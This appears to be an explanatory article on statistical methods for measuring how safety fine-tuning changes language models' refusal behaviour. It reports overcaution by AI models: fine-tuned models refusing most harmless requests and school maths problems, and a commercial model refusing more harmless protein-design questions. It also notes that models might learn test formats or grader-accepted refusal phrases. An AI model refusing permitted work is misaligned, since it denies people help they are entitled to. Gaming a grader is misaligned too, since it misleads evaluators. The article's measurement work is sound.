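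Much of this is stretching the scale again, since pⁿ is just p on another scale. The extra precision comes from running 100 times as many attempts. But repeated attempts can also distinguish a model that fails every prompt 1% of the time from one that always fails 1% of the prompts and never fails the rest. Both have a 99% safe rate on a single run, but over 100 attempts per prompt, the first gives only safe answers on 37% of prompts and the second on 99%. Fine-tuning that removes a few consistent weaknesses is different from fine-tuning that makes every failure slightly rarer, even if both produce the same raw gain.

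Repeated attempts on a few prompts can't replace a wide range of prompts, because they show only how the model responds to those few. They also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, a model that always responds safely will appear to fail about 10% of prompts after 100 attempts at each. OpenAI notes that both the model and the grader must be reliable across all the attempts, and expects the results to vary more as the number of attempts grows.

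OpenAI has also estimated rare failures from a very large number of ordinary conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that 8.6 in 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 35,000 replies without a failure to rule out a rate that high. The simulation predicted that sexual content violations would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, a change that a test with a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss. This method works well for estimating how much harm training prevents, but it requires a great deal of user traffic.

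### Graded scores and token probabilities

Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if the judge placed it in the highest safety category, so a slight lapse and full compliance counted equally. Item response theory can handle several categories through the *graded response model*, in which the chance of reaching category k or better is

P = σ(a(θ − b_k)),

with a separate difficulty b_k for each category.

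Separating borderline responses from fully safe ones can help considerably when nearly every answer is already safe. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are fully safe, 9% are borderline and 1% are clearly harmful. If only clearly harmful responses count as failures, the model starts with a 99% pass rate, and detecting a 2.5-fold rise in the odds of passing takes about 3,060 prompts. If training raises the odds of a *fully* safe response by the same factor, detecting that rise takes 311 prompts. This reduction depends on training raising both odds equally and on judges marking borderline responses consistently, which they often don't.

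Graded tests can also stop being informative well below 100%. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against detailed criteria, is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models. GPT-5 scored 57.7 points and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0, but on a newer version for clinicians they scored 46.2 and 60.5. Longer answers can also score higher because they have more chances to meet the criteria. When OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1's score on the original HealthBench fell from 64.2 points to 50.9.

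A language model's probabilities offer still finer detail. Before the model writes each *token*, a word or part of a word, it calculates a probability for every possible token. If it must answer a multiple-choice question immediately, a tester can read off the probability of the correct option. A yes-or-no score would treat two models as equal if both chose the safe option, even if one gave it a probability of 60% and the other 99%.

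Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit the two-parameter model to the probabilities that language models assign to the correct option, alongside ordinary yes-or-no answers. In effect, they let y, the observed response in the likelihood formula, take any value from 0 to 1. If the fitted curve predicts 0.6 and a language model assigns 0.7 to the correct option, the estimate of its ability, θ, goes up slightly. In their simulations, adding language models with known probabilities improved the estimates of item parameters more efficiently than adding ones with only yes-or-no answers. Adding yes-or-no answers to an already precise set of probabilities could make the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisy answers as much weight as the precise probabilities.

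The method assumes that the probability a model gives the correct option equals, on average, how often it answers correctly. Takayama and Shimizu applied it to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using data from two public leaderboards, and found that estimates of θ shifted systematically with the leaderboards' testing procedures. The method also needs next-token probabilities, which many companies don't reveal, and models that reason before answering have no single one to use. Most safety tests also ask for free text, where a response can begin as a refusal and then supply harmful information. For now, the method best suits multiple-choice safety tests of open models that answer immediately.

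### False ceilings

Sometimes a model stops improving on a test because the remaining "failures" are errors in the test. If 2% of items have the wrong answer marked as correct, a perfect model will score 98%. If a model's true failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, its measured failure rate will fall from 3.0% to 2.1%, a drop of 29% instead of 90%. The same 90% drop from a higher failure rate would be distorted much less, so wrong labels make fine-tuning look less effective on models that were already safe.

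Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. They used a four-parameter model,

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)),

in which the upper limit d is the chance that an extremely strong model gives the answer marked as correct. For each item, they compared how well the data fit with d = 1 and with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, models become *less* likely to choose the marked answer as they get stronger, which suggests that the marked answer is wrong.

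This method flagged 874 items. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, classed 81% of them as mislabelled or too subjective to have one correct answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Five sets of safety questions contained 164 of the flagged items, which made up 4% to 7% of the usable items in each set. In these sets, a model picks the best of several responses, so tests of a model's own responses may have a different error rate.

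Land and Bikel point out that the method can't distinguish a wrong label from a plausible wrong answer that strong models tend to choose, so a person still has to review the flagged items. It also needs many models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, the share that were truly mislabelled fell from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven. Researchers who fine-tune a handful of models would have to borrow results from elsewhere. Saturation makes the task harder because the method has no differences to compare when every model answers an item the same way. In the easiest set of safety questions, Land and Bikel had to exclude about a third of the items before fitting, mostly for this reason.

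A model deserves suspicion if it scores higher than a test's label errors should allow. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a model can reach 99.5% only by agreeing with most of the wrong ones. Land and Bikel found one model, trained to score the responses of other models, that agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. That model may have seen the test items during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test.

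## Does the effect differ between models or between items?

Training that closely matches some test items can raise the rate of safe responses on those items and leave the others unchanged. A model that already responded safely to the matching items has little room to improve, so the training seems to affect it less than it affects a model that was failing them. Yet on any given item, the training may have multiplied the odds of a safe response by the same factor for both models.

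Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, showed that total scores can't distinguish this case from one where the effect really depends on the test-taker. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary maths programmes. The first gives extra tutoring to pupils who are behind, and they improve on every kind of question. The second teaches basic skills to all pupils, and they improve on easy questions but not on hard ones. Under both programmes, the weaker pupils' total scores rise the most. A school that wants its stronger pupils to improve too should extend the tutoring to them under the first programme, but teach harder material under the second.

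### One set of totals, two explanations

The earlier test has three items, of difficulty −2, 0 and 2. If fine-tuning raises every model's log-odds of a safe response by 2 logits on the easy item, 1 on the middle item and 0 on the hard item, the average effect is 1 logit whether a model starts at θ = 0 or θ = 3.

Now suppose a different kind of training adds 0.73 logits on each of the three items for the first model and 0.15 on each for the second. The table shows the safe rates under each kind of training.

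| Model | Item | Before | After, if the effect differs between items | After, if the effect differs between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | Easy | 88.1% | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| | Middle | 50.0% | 73.1% | 67.5% |
| | Hard | 11.9% | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| | **Whole test** | **50.0%** | **61.1%** | **61.1%** |
| θ = 3 | Easy | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| | Middle | 95.3% | 98.2% | 95.9% |
| | Hard | 73.1% | 73.1% | 76.0% |
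| | **Whole test** | **89.2%** | **90.4%** | **90.4%** |

The raw gains are 11.1 points for the first model and 1.2 for the second, whichever kind of training they had. Converting the overall safe rates to logits still gives unequal gains, of 0.45 and 0.13.

Ordinary item response scoring doesn't solve the problem either. A Rasch fit estimates θ from the total score alone, so with the original difficulties, it gives shifts of 0.73 and 0.15 for both kinds of training. Those shifts are correct for the second kind, but for the first kind they turn one average effect of 1 logit into two effects that differ by a factor of five. Re-estimating the difficulties from the combined results doesn't help, because the total scores still determine each model's θ.

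The results for individual items distinguish the two explanations. The first model's safe rate on the hard item stays at 11.9% if the effect differs between items, but rises to 21.9% if it differs between models.

### A separate effect for each item

Gilbert and his coauthors add one term to the Rasch model:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − bᵢ + (β₁ + ζᵢ)T.

T is 0 before training and 1 after it (in a randomised trial, it is 1 for the treated group). β₁ is the average effect in logits, and ζᵢ is the effect on item i minus that average. σ_ζ is the standard deviation of these differences, and ρ is their correlation with the items' positions on the difficulty scale. In the worked case, β₁ is 1, the three values of ζ are 1, 0 and −1, and σ_ζ is 0.82.

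The sign of ρ depends on whether b measures easiness or difficulty. Gilbert and his coauthors write +bᵢ where the formula above has −bᵢ, so their b measures easiness, and a positive ρ means that easy items benefit most. If b measures difficulty, as it does above, the same pattern gives a negative ρ. The values of ρ below follow Gilbert's convention, so ρ is +1 in the worked case.

The formula also explains why the totals mislead. Training that mainly helps on easy items makes them easier still, which spreads the items further apart. In the worked case, the difficulties move from −2, 0 and 2 to −4, −1 and 2. If σ_b is the standard deviation of the item locations before training, the standard deviation afterwards is

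√(σ_b² + σ_ζ² + 2ρσ_bσ_ζ),

which here rises from 1.63 to 2.45. When items are further apart, the total score climbs more slowly as θ increases, so test-takers with a low θ seem to have gained on those with a high one. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues give an approximation for the size of this change. If a treatment doubles the spread from 1 to 2, each extra unit of θ raises the logit of the total score by about 0.65 instead of 0.86.

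Training that mainly helps on hard items has the opposite result. If it adds nothing on the easy item, 1 logit on the middle item and 2 on the hard one, the difficulties move closer together. The Rasch fit then gives a shift of 1.37 for the model at θ = 0 and 1.72 for the model at θ = 3. The safer model therefore seems to have responded more strongly, although the average effect is 1 logit for both. Item effects can also hide a real difference between test-takers if the two act in opposite directions.

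To allow for both possibilities, the analyst adds a term β₃XT, where X is the test-taker's score before treatment, and estimates β₃ together with the item effects. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues used this approach in a randomised trial of a reading programme for second-grade pupils. They found that the correlation between item easiness and the size of the effect explained any apparent difference in benefit between pupils with high and low pretest scores. A school looking only at total scores could have concluded that the programme suited some pupils better than others.

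Researchers need to measure item effects in logits because the same rise in θ adds different numbers of percentage points on easy and hard items. Even in logits, differences in discrimination can show up as item effects in a Rasch-type model. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues refitted their data with a model that allows discrimination to vary. The new estimates of σ_ζ correlated at 0.92 with the originals and were usually larger, so unequal discrimination doesn't explain their results.

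### Uncertainty from the choice of items

If items respond differently to training, the measured average effect depends partly on which items the test happens to include. The standard error of β₁ becomes

√(V + σ_ζ²/I),

where I is the number of items and V is the squared standard error from a model that assumes the same effect on every item. Testing more people, or running each prompt more often, reduces V but leaves σ_ζ²/I unchanged. Only more items reduce the second term.

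A reader can use this formula to check a published result without seeing the item data. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues take an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, which is three standard errors from zero. A σ_ζ of 0.52 would be enough to make this effect statistically insignificant on a test with 20 items, as would 0.37 on a test with 10. They observed item effects that varied this much in real trials.

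The extra term matters only for generalising beyond the items on the test, so a developer who cares only about 20 particular prompts can ignore it. It also matters less for comparing two models than for estimating the effect on either one. If both models answer the same items, and training affects each item equally in both, an unusually responsive item raises both estimated effects by the same amount in logits, so the difference between them stays the same. The uncertainty doesn't cancel if training affects different items in each model, for instance because it filled different gaps.

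The same quantities give a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the effect on a single untested item of the same general kind 95% of the time:

β₁ ± 1.96√(V + σ_ζ²/I + σ_ζ²).

An ordinary confidence interval narrows towards zero width as the study grows, but the prediction interval doesn't. If the effects vary widely, we can't accurately predict the effect on one item even when we know the average exactly.

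*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) combines 24 trials of a common class of antidepressants. Doctors rated the symptoms of 5,313 patients on a 17-item scale after six weeks. On average, the drugs lowered the log-odds of a worse rating by 0.20. The effects on individual items had a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large as the average. Allowing for this variation almost doubled the standard error of the average effect, from 0.027 to 0.052, which is the same increase that losing three quarters of the patients would cause.

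The 95% confidence interval for the average effect ran from −0.31 to −0.10, so the drugs clearly helped overall. The prediction interval for an untested symptom ran from −0.58 to +0.17. If the effects on different symptoms follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, the drugs would worsen about one in seven untested symptoms. This is medically plausible, because these drugs are known to cause insomnia and loss of appetite, which also count as symptoms of depression.

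The drugs would have looked considerably more effective in a trial that used only six of the 17 items. These six form a well-known shorter scale that covers symptoms such as low mood, guilt and anxiety. The average effect was −0.38 on these six and −0.11 on the other eleven.

### How much item effects vary in practice

Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues fitted the item-level model to 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health, with 5.8 million responses in all. In the most extreme case, allowing for item effects increased the standard error more than fourfold, which is equivalent to having one sixteenth as many participants. In other datasets, it made almost no difference. The researchers chose trials with publicly available data, so the collection can't show how common large item effects are in general.

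Two of the trials suggest when to expect effects to differ between items. One tested whether promoting face masks in Bangladesh reduced COVID-19 symptoms, and the effects on different symptoms were nearly equal. That makes sense if masks prevent the infection that causes all the symptoms. The other measured vocabulary after a reading programme, and the effects varied greatly from word to word, with one exceeding three standard deviations. The lessons may have taught some of the tested words and not others. Across the collection, item effects varied less on standardised tests than on tests that researchers wrote themselves.

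The correlation ρ ranged from nearly −1 to nearly +1, so programmes don't consistently help most on easy items or on hard ones. But the correlation tended to be similar for different outcomes of the same programme. A programme in Ghana helped most on the easiest items in maths, English and the local language, while an American reading programme helped more on harder material. If fine-tuning recipes behave the same way, already safe models could look unresponsive to a recipe on several tests, and agreement between those tests would not make the conclusion more reliable.

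The 75 datasets also support the explanation based on the spread of the items. The more a treatment spread the items out, the more the simpler model exaggerated the benefit to low scorers compared with the item-level model (a correlation of −0.78 between the spread and the change in β₃). But the correction doesn't always matter. In the antidepressant trials, ρ was about −0.5, yet allowing for it barely changed the estimated relationship between the drugs' effect and how severe patients' depression was at the start.

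An average effect near zero can also hide large item effects. Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix, in *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, studied a reading programme with about 8,000 third-grade pupils. They found effects on individual items even though the average effect was null. The reading passage that a question belonged to accounted for about 90% of the variation in effects between items.

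### Applying this to fine-tuning

These studies all tested people, so they apply to fine-tuning only by analogy. However, there is evidence that the relative difficulty of items can change for language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared item difficulties in English with those in other languages. After correction for the overall difference between the languages, an average of 48.3% of items on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, and 31.8% on MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits respectively, larger than many of the gains a fine-tuning study might try to compare. Translating a prompt differs from training a model, but these results make it unsafe to assume that item difficulties stay fixed when conditions change.

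The most obvious way for fine-tuning to produce item effects is through training data that resemble some test items more than others. For example, a course on fractions will mainly improve the fraction questions on a general maths test. Similarly, a training set might consist mostly of blunt harmful requests, while the test includes both blunt and disguised ones. Blunt requests are usually the easier items, so, as in the worked case, models that were already safe would appear to respond less to fine-tuning. A training set full of disguised requests could make the same models appear to respond more.

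A model could also learn the format of the test. Pupils who learn to eliminate wrong options do better on multiple-choice questions but not on open ones. Fine-tuning might likewise teach a model to choose the most cautious-sounding option from a list, with little effect on what it writes in a long conversation. It might also teach the model to begin with a phrase that the grader accepts as a refusal. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues mention a similar problem with surveys, where a treatment can make participants better at recognising the answers researchers want.

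Item effects could also explain why Apertus-v1.5 gained so much less in logits than the other three models in Neuwinger and colleagues' study. The recipe may do little for the hardest prompts in any model, and those prompts may account for most of Apertus-v1.5's remaining failures. If so, the developers should add harder prompts to the training data, and they would have no reason to think that this model is harder to train than the others.

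One way to check could be to look at how the other three models changed on the prompts that Apertus-v1.5 failed before fine-tuning. If those models hardly improved on them either, the items are the more likely explanation. If they improved a lot, Apertus-v1.5 probably did respond less to fine-tuning. This check would require a new run of the pre-fine-tuning version of Apertus-v1.5 on the same prompts, because some of its original failures will have been due to chance.

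Fitting the full item-level model is harder. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues recommend at least 500 people and 20 items, and few fine-tuning studies include close to 500 models. But a language model can answer the same prompt hundreds of times. For the worked model at θ = 0, about 200 runs of the hard prompt before training and 200 after would separate the two explanations by roughly three standard errors. For the model at θ = 3, the explanations predict safe rates of 73.1% and 76.0% on that prompt, and the same separation would take about 4,600 runs before training and 4,600 after. The check therefore needs far fewer runs on models that start well below the ceiling.

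With enough runs, a tester can calculate the change in log-odds for each prompt and then average the changes. In the worked case, this gives the correct answer of 1 logit for both models. Averaging the safe rates first and then converting them to logits gave 0.45 and 0.13 instead.

This method fails on prompts where a model is safe in every run, both before and after training. The observed effect is zero even if the model's true failure rate fell from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues warn that, for this reason, items at the ceiling or floor can be mistaken for evidence of item effects. A tester who finds no gain on the easiest prompts should check whether the scores had room to improve before concluding that training had no effect.

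When item effects exist, the tester can look for their cause by labelling each item, for example by whether the training data contain a similar prompt, and estimating how well the label predicts ζᵢ. The researchers established the role of the reading passages this way. In the antidepressant trials, whether a symptom was on the six-item scale explained half of the variation, and ρ fell almost to zero once this label was included. The drugs had seemed to work best on common symptoms mostly because those symptoms were on the six-item scale.

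### When the latent model is wrong

The item-level model relaxes one assumption of the Rasch model but adds others. It assumes that a treatment moves everyone by the same amount in θ, apart from any differences linked to the starting score. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, argue that item response models with this assumption can give biased results when the treatment affects people differently.

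Fu and Green simulated an experiment with five outcome measures and a treatment that raised the latent outcome by exactly 2 for everyone. A hierarchical item response model that Stoetzer and coauthors had proposed for experiments recovered the correct effect. When Fu and Green let the effect vary from person to person, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimates became substantially biased. The variation had doubled the variance of the latent outcome in the treated group, but the model assumes equal variance in both groups.

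This is a difficulty for anyone using such a model to test whether language models respond differently to training. But the simulation varied the effect between people, not between items, and it didn't test the item-level model of Gilbert and his coauthors. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues cite other simulations in which models like theirs estimated the average effect fairly well despite unequal variances. A study with only a few language models can also avoid the assumption by estimating a separate effect for each one.

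Fu and Green prefer linear methods. They recommend adding up many yes-or-no answers until the total is roughly proportional to the latent outcome, with few people near the top or bottom of the scale. Safety tests rarely meet the second condition because many models score near 100%. Adding up the answers also discards the item-level information needed to tell whether the effect differs between models or between items. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues report that linear models failed to solve the identification problem even when they included a separate effect for each item.

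Fu and Green also discuss treatments that affect a measure by some route other than the latent outcome, as learning a test's format would. In their simulations, one such measure biased the estimated effect, but adding valid measures reduced the bias. This is a reason to mix formats in a safety test, so that a trick that works on multiple-choice questions can raise only part of the score.

Their most cautious option is to estimate the effect on each measure separately, without assuming a latent variable, and then check whether a single latent variable could explain the results. They tried this on an experiment in which canvassers talked to voters about immigration. The conversations raised an index of attitudes by 0.42 and an index of policy views by 0.69. A latent variable model in which one unit on the first index corresponds to 1.55 units on the second fitted the data about as well as estimating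 the two effects separately, so there was no sign that the conversations had changed either index in a way the latent variable couldn't explain.

Researchers with too few models for the item-level approach can use a similar method with groups of items. They can report separate gains in logits for blunt requests, disguised requests and multiple-choice questions, provided that the items within each group are about equally difficult. For the first kind of training in the worked case, they would report gains of 2, 1 and 0 logits for both models.

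## Do safety tests measure one thing?

If a safety test measures more than one tendency, we can't tell which model improved more by comparing their gains in θ, because the models may have improved on different ones. Similarly, if two pupils each gain ten marks on an exam that mixes arithmetic and spelling, one by learning to divide and the other by learning to spell, we can't say which pupil improved more.

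An item response model can include two latent tendencies, θ₁ and θ₂:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d),

where a₁ and a₂ show how strongly the item depends on each tendency and d sets how easy the item is. If training changes the tendencies by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the log-odds of a safe response change by a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂. Suppose training raises only θ₁ in one model and only θ₂ in another, by one unit each. On items with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.5, the first model gains 2 logits and the second gains 0.5. On items with those values swapped, the second model gains more. Better statistics can't settle which model responded more strongly, since the answer depends on the mix of items.

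### What eight safety tests have in common

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight public safety tests to 192 language models and kept the 5,067 items on which the models' results differed. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each test, which gave each language model eight values of θ. For the 134 models with a valid score on every item, they then used *factor analysis* to look for a few unobserved quantities, or factors, that could produce the correlations between the eight values.

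One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

The first factor matters most for interpreting gains. Estimates of θ from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with θ from OR-Bench-Hard, which gives models credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. A model that gains on HarmBench may have become better at recognising harm, or it may refuse more requests of every kind.

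The other two factors are harder to interpret. Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests, but it grouped with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rather than with HarmBench. The third factor links AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with a set of health questions. These are the only two of the eight tests that score responses by matching set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Some statistical criteria supported two factors and others three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" firmly established.

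They also showed that θ rises easily without any training. A system prompt telling models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible raised θ on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 logits. Neuwinger and colleagues' fine-tuning raised Olmo's and Llama's scores by about 2.2 logits on the multilingual version of that test, although the units are not quite the same.

### Refusing more, or telling requests apart

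*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two kinds of change. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

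where z converts a rate to a probit. The *discriminability* d′ measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The *criterion* c measures its reluctance to refuse, so a lower c means more refusals of both kinds.

Imagine two models that both refuse 5% of harmless requests. Training lowers c by 0.76 in each and leaves d′ unchanged.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
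|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 94.6% | 5% | 18.9% |
| E | 99% | 99.9% | 5% | 18.9% |

Training increased Model D's and Model E's tendency to refuse by the same amount, and both now refuse nearly four times as many harmless requests as before. On harmful requests, however, D gained 14.6 points and E only 0.9, because E was already near the ceiling. Tests that use only harmful requests therefore understate the effect on E, whose refusals of harmless requests had plenty of room to rise.

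Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. In every model, prompts that emphasised refusing gave a lower c than prompts that emphasised answering (0.30 against 0.55 on average). The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′, which varied mainly from model to model. Changing a system prompt is different from fine-tuning a model, however, and three of the 13 models answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

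Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that fine-tuning can change either quantity. They studied how models decide whether an action, such as using a tool, is warranted. They made models readier to act by adjusting their internal activity, then trained the original models to imitate the adjusted versions. This moved the criterion without significantly changing how well the models told warranted actions from unwarranted ones. Training on the correct answers improved that ability and also moved the criterion. The shift towards acting raised accuracy in models that had started out too reluctant and lowered it in models that had started out too willing.

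### Two near-perfect scores with different costs

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which rarely refused anything. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. One version of the data used about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless requests, and the other used 248 requests made by removing the harmful intent from the harmful ones. The table shows how often each model refused, with d′ calculated from SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard.

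| Model | Harmless training data | SORRY-Bench (harmful) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | School maths problems | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before training | 14.3% | 16.8% | 0% | −0.11 |
| | General instructions | 98.6% | 99.9% | 95.8% | −0.76 |
| | Matched requests | 92.1% | 59.2% | 1.0% | 1.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Before training | 9.3% | 10.4% | 0% | −0.06 |
| | General instructions | 99.6% | 99.6% | 30.4% | 0.00 |
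| | Matched requests | 95.2% | 51.6% | 0% | 1.62 |

With general instructions, both models went from refusing almost nothing on SORRY-Bench to refusing almost everything. But Llama now also refused 96% of school maths problems and Qwen refused 30%, and neither model separated SORRY-Bench from OR-Bench-Hard noticeably better than before. Testing only harmful requests would have missed these problems and made the training look extremely successful on both models. With matched requests, the gains on SORRY-Bench were slightly smaller, but d′ rose considerably.

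These are extreme cases. The OR-Bench-Hard prompts are designed to look harmful, so d′ would be higher with ordinary harmless requests. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for set phrases.

A test at its ceiling can hide a similar change between versions of a commercial model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) includes 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 each refused them in all 75 attempts. On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, however, the first two versions refused 33% of harmless protein-design questions and Opus 4.7 refused 77%. *Youden's J*, which here is the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Weidener and colleagues think the refusals reflect Anthropic's whole service, including its filters, and can't be attributed to the model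 itself. The example therefore doesn't show what effect fine-tuning had.

### Does more safety always mean more over-refusal?

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation (−0.03) between harmful compliance and over-refusal across 21 open models. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata-7B had much higher rates of both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

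This result seems to conflict with the strong negative correlations in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation across 21 models runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. One possible explanation is that the models differ widely in d′ as well as in c. Differences in c make one error rate rise as the other falls, while differences in d′ make both rise or fall together, so the two effects can cancel out. Several models also almost never complied with harmful requests, and this floor effect would weaken any correlation.

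Both correlations compare different models at one moment, so neither shows how training changes a particular model. Compared with general instructions, Xue and colleagues' matched requests greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased harmful compliance. A developer can therefore influence the trade-off through the training data. To measure how a given recipe affects that trade-off, a tester needs to run both harmful and harmless requests before and after training.

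### Safety tests that track reasoning

Some safety scores depend on skills that have little to do with safety. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, fits an item response model with several latent quantities to the results of 100 open models on ten safety tests and six general reasoning tests. The fitting did not use these two categories, but it found two main quantities, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

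Scores on BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. One of its questions involves a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before any stereotype about age can matter. Fine-tuning that improves reasoning could therefore raise a BBQ score without making a model less biased, and a model that reasons poorly at the start would have more to gain.

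WMDP, by contrast, tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and models score better when they don't provide it. These scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, so training that damages a model's knowledge could look like a safety improvement.

Even a test that mostly measures safety can contain items that don't. HarmBench scores correlated strongly with the safety quantity (0.90 in absolute value), but the correlation was much weaker for its requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics. Scores on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, correlated with both reasoning (0.46) and safety (0.53 in absolute value).

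Ai2 warns that the factors an analysis finds depend on which tests it includes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study included no general reasoning tests, so reasoning could hardly have emerged as a separate factor. Ai2's models also all date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

### Items that change their meaning

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if models with the same θ have the same chance of a safe response to each item, whichever group they belong to. For fine-tuning, the groups are the models before and after training, and the condition is

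P(safe | θ, before) = P(safe | θ, after)

for every item and every θ. An item that breaks this condition shows differential item functioning. If only its difficulty changes, the differential functioning is *uniform*. If its discrimination changes too, it is *non-uniform*. The item effects ζᵢ in Gilbert and his coauthors' model are uniform differential functioning between the treated and untreated groups.

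Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, looked for such items in a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested 16 models, most of them with several settings for how randomly the model picks its words, which made 61 configurations. Their formula for the log-odds of a safe response is

α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)].

Here α is the prompt's discrimination, θ is the model's tendency in English, and δ is the model's adjustment for the other language. The term β is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γ is the language's general effect on difficulty. The term τ is the differential item functioning, meaning the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language.

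After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of the prompts checked were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%. Translation had changed the meaning of a few prompts, in one case turning "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The models also differed in which language was least safe. It was English for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations.

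Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that safety is mostly one-dimensional, since models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. But a general readiness to refuse would produce the same pattern, and their main test, which was meant to contain only harmful prompts, had no separate set of harmless requests that could reveal it. The finding is therefore consistent with the 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but it doesn't rule out that telling harmful requests from harmless ones is a separate ability.

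### Checking the items before and after training

Comparing item difficulties before and after training only works if both sets are on the same scale. For translated tests, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* links the scales through *anchor items*, which it treats as equally difficult in both languages. For fine-tuning, the anchors would be items that are as difficult after training as they were before.

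The result depends on the choice of anchors. Suppose training raises the log-odds of a safe response by 1 on half of the items and does nothing on the rest. If the unaffected items are the anchors, θ has not changed and half of the test has become easier. If the affected items are the anchors, θ has risen by 1 and the other half has become harder. Both accounts predict the same responses, so we cannot choose between them by collecting more data.

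Choosing anchors automatically can fail for this reason. Zhang and colleagues used their method to choose 40 anchors in simulated tests where they knew which prompts had shifted. When half of the prompts had shifted, 4% of the chosen anchors were bad if the shifts were split equally between the two directions, but 60% were bad if the shifts all went in the same direction, which is worse than picking at random. Safety training usually shifts prompts in the same direction, so researchers should choose anchors before they see the results. They could choose prompts unlike anything in the training data, in which case θ would measure how far the training carried over to unfamiliar requests.

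This check also needs many models in each group. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI test data often differ from the human data for which statisticians developed the standard estimation methods.

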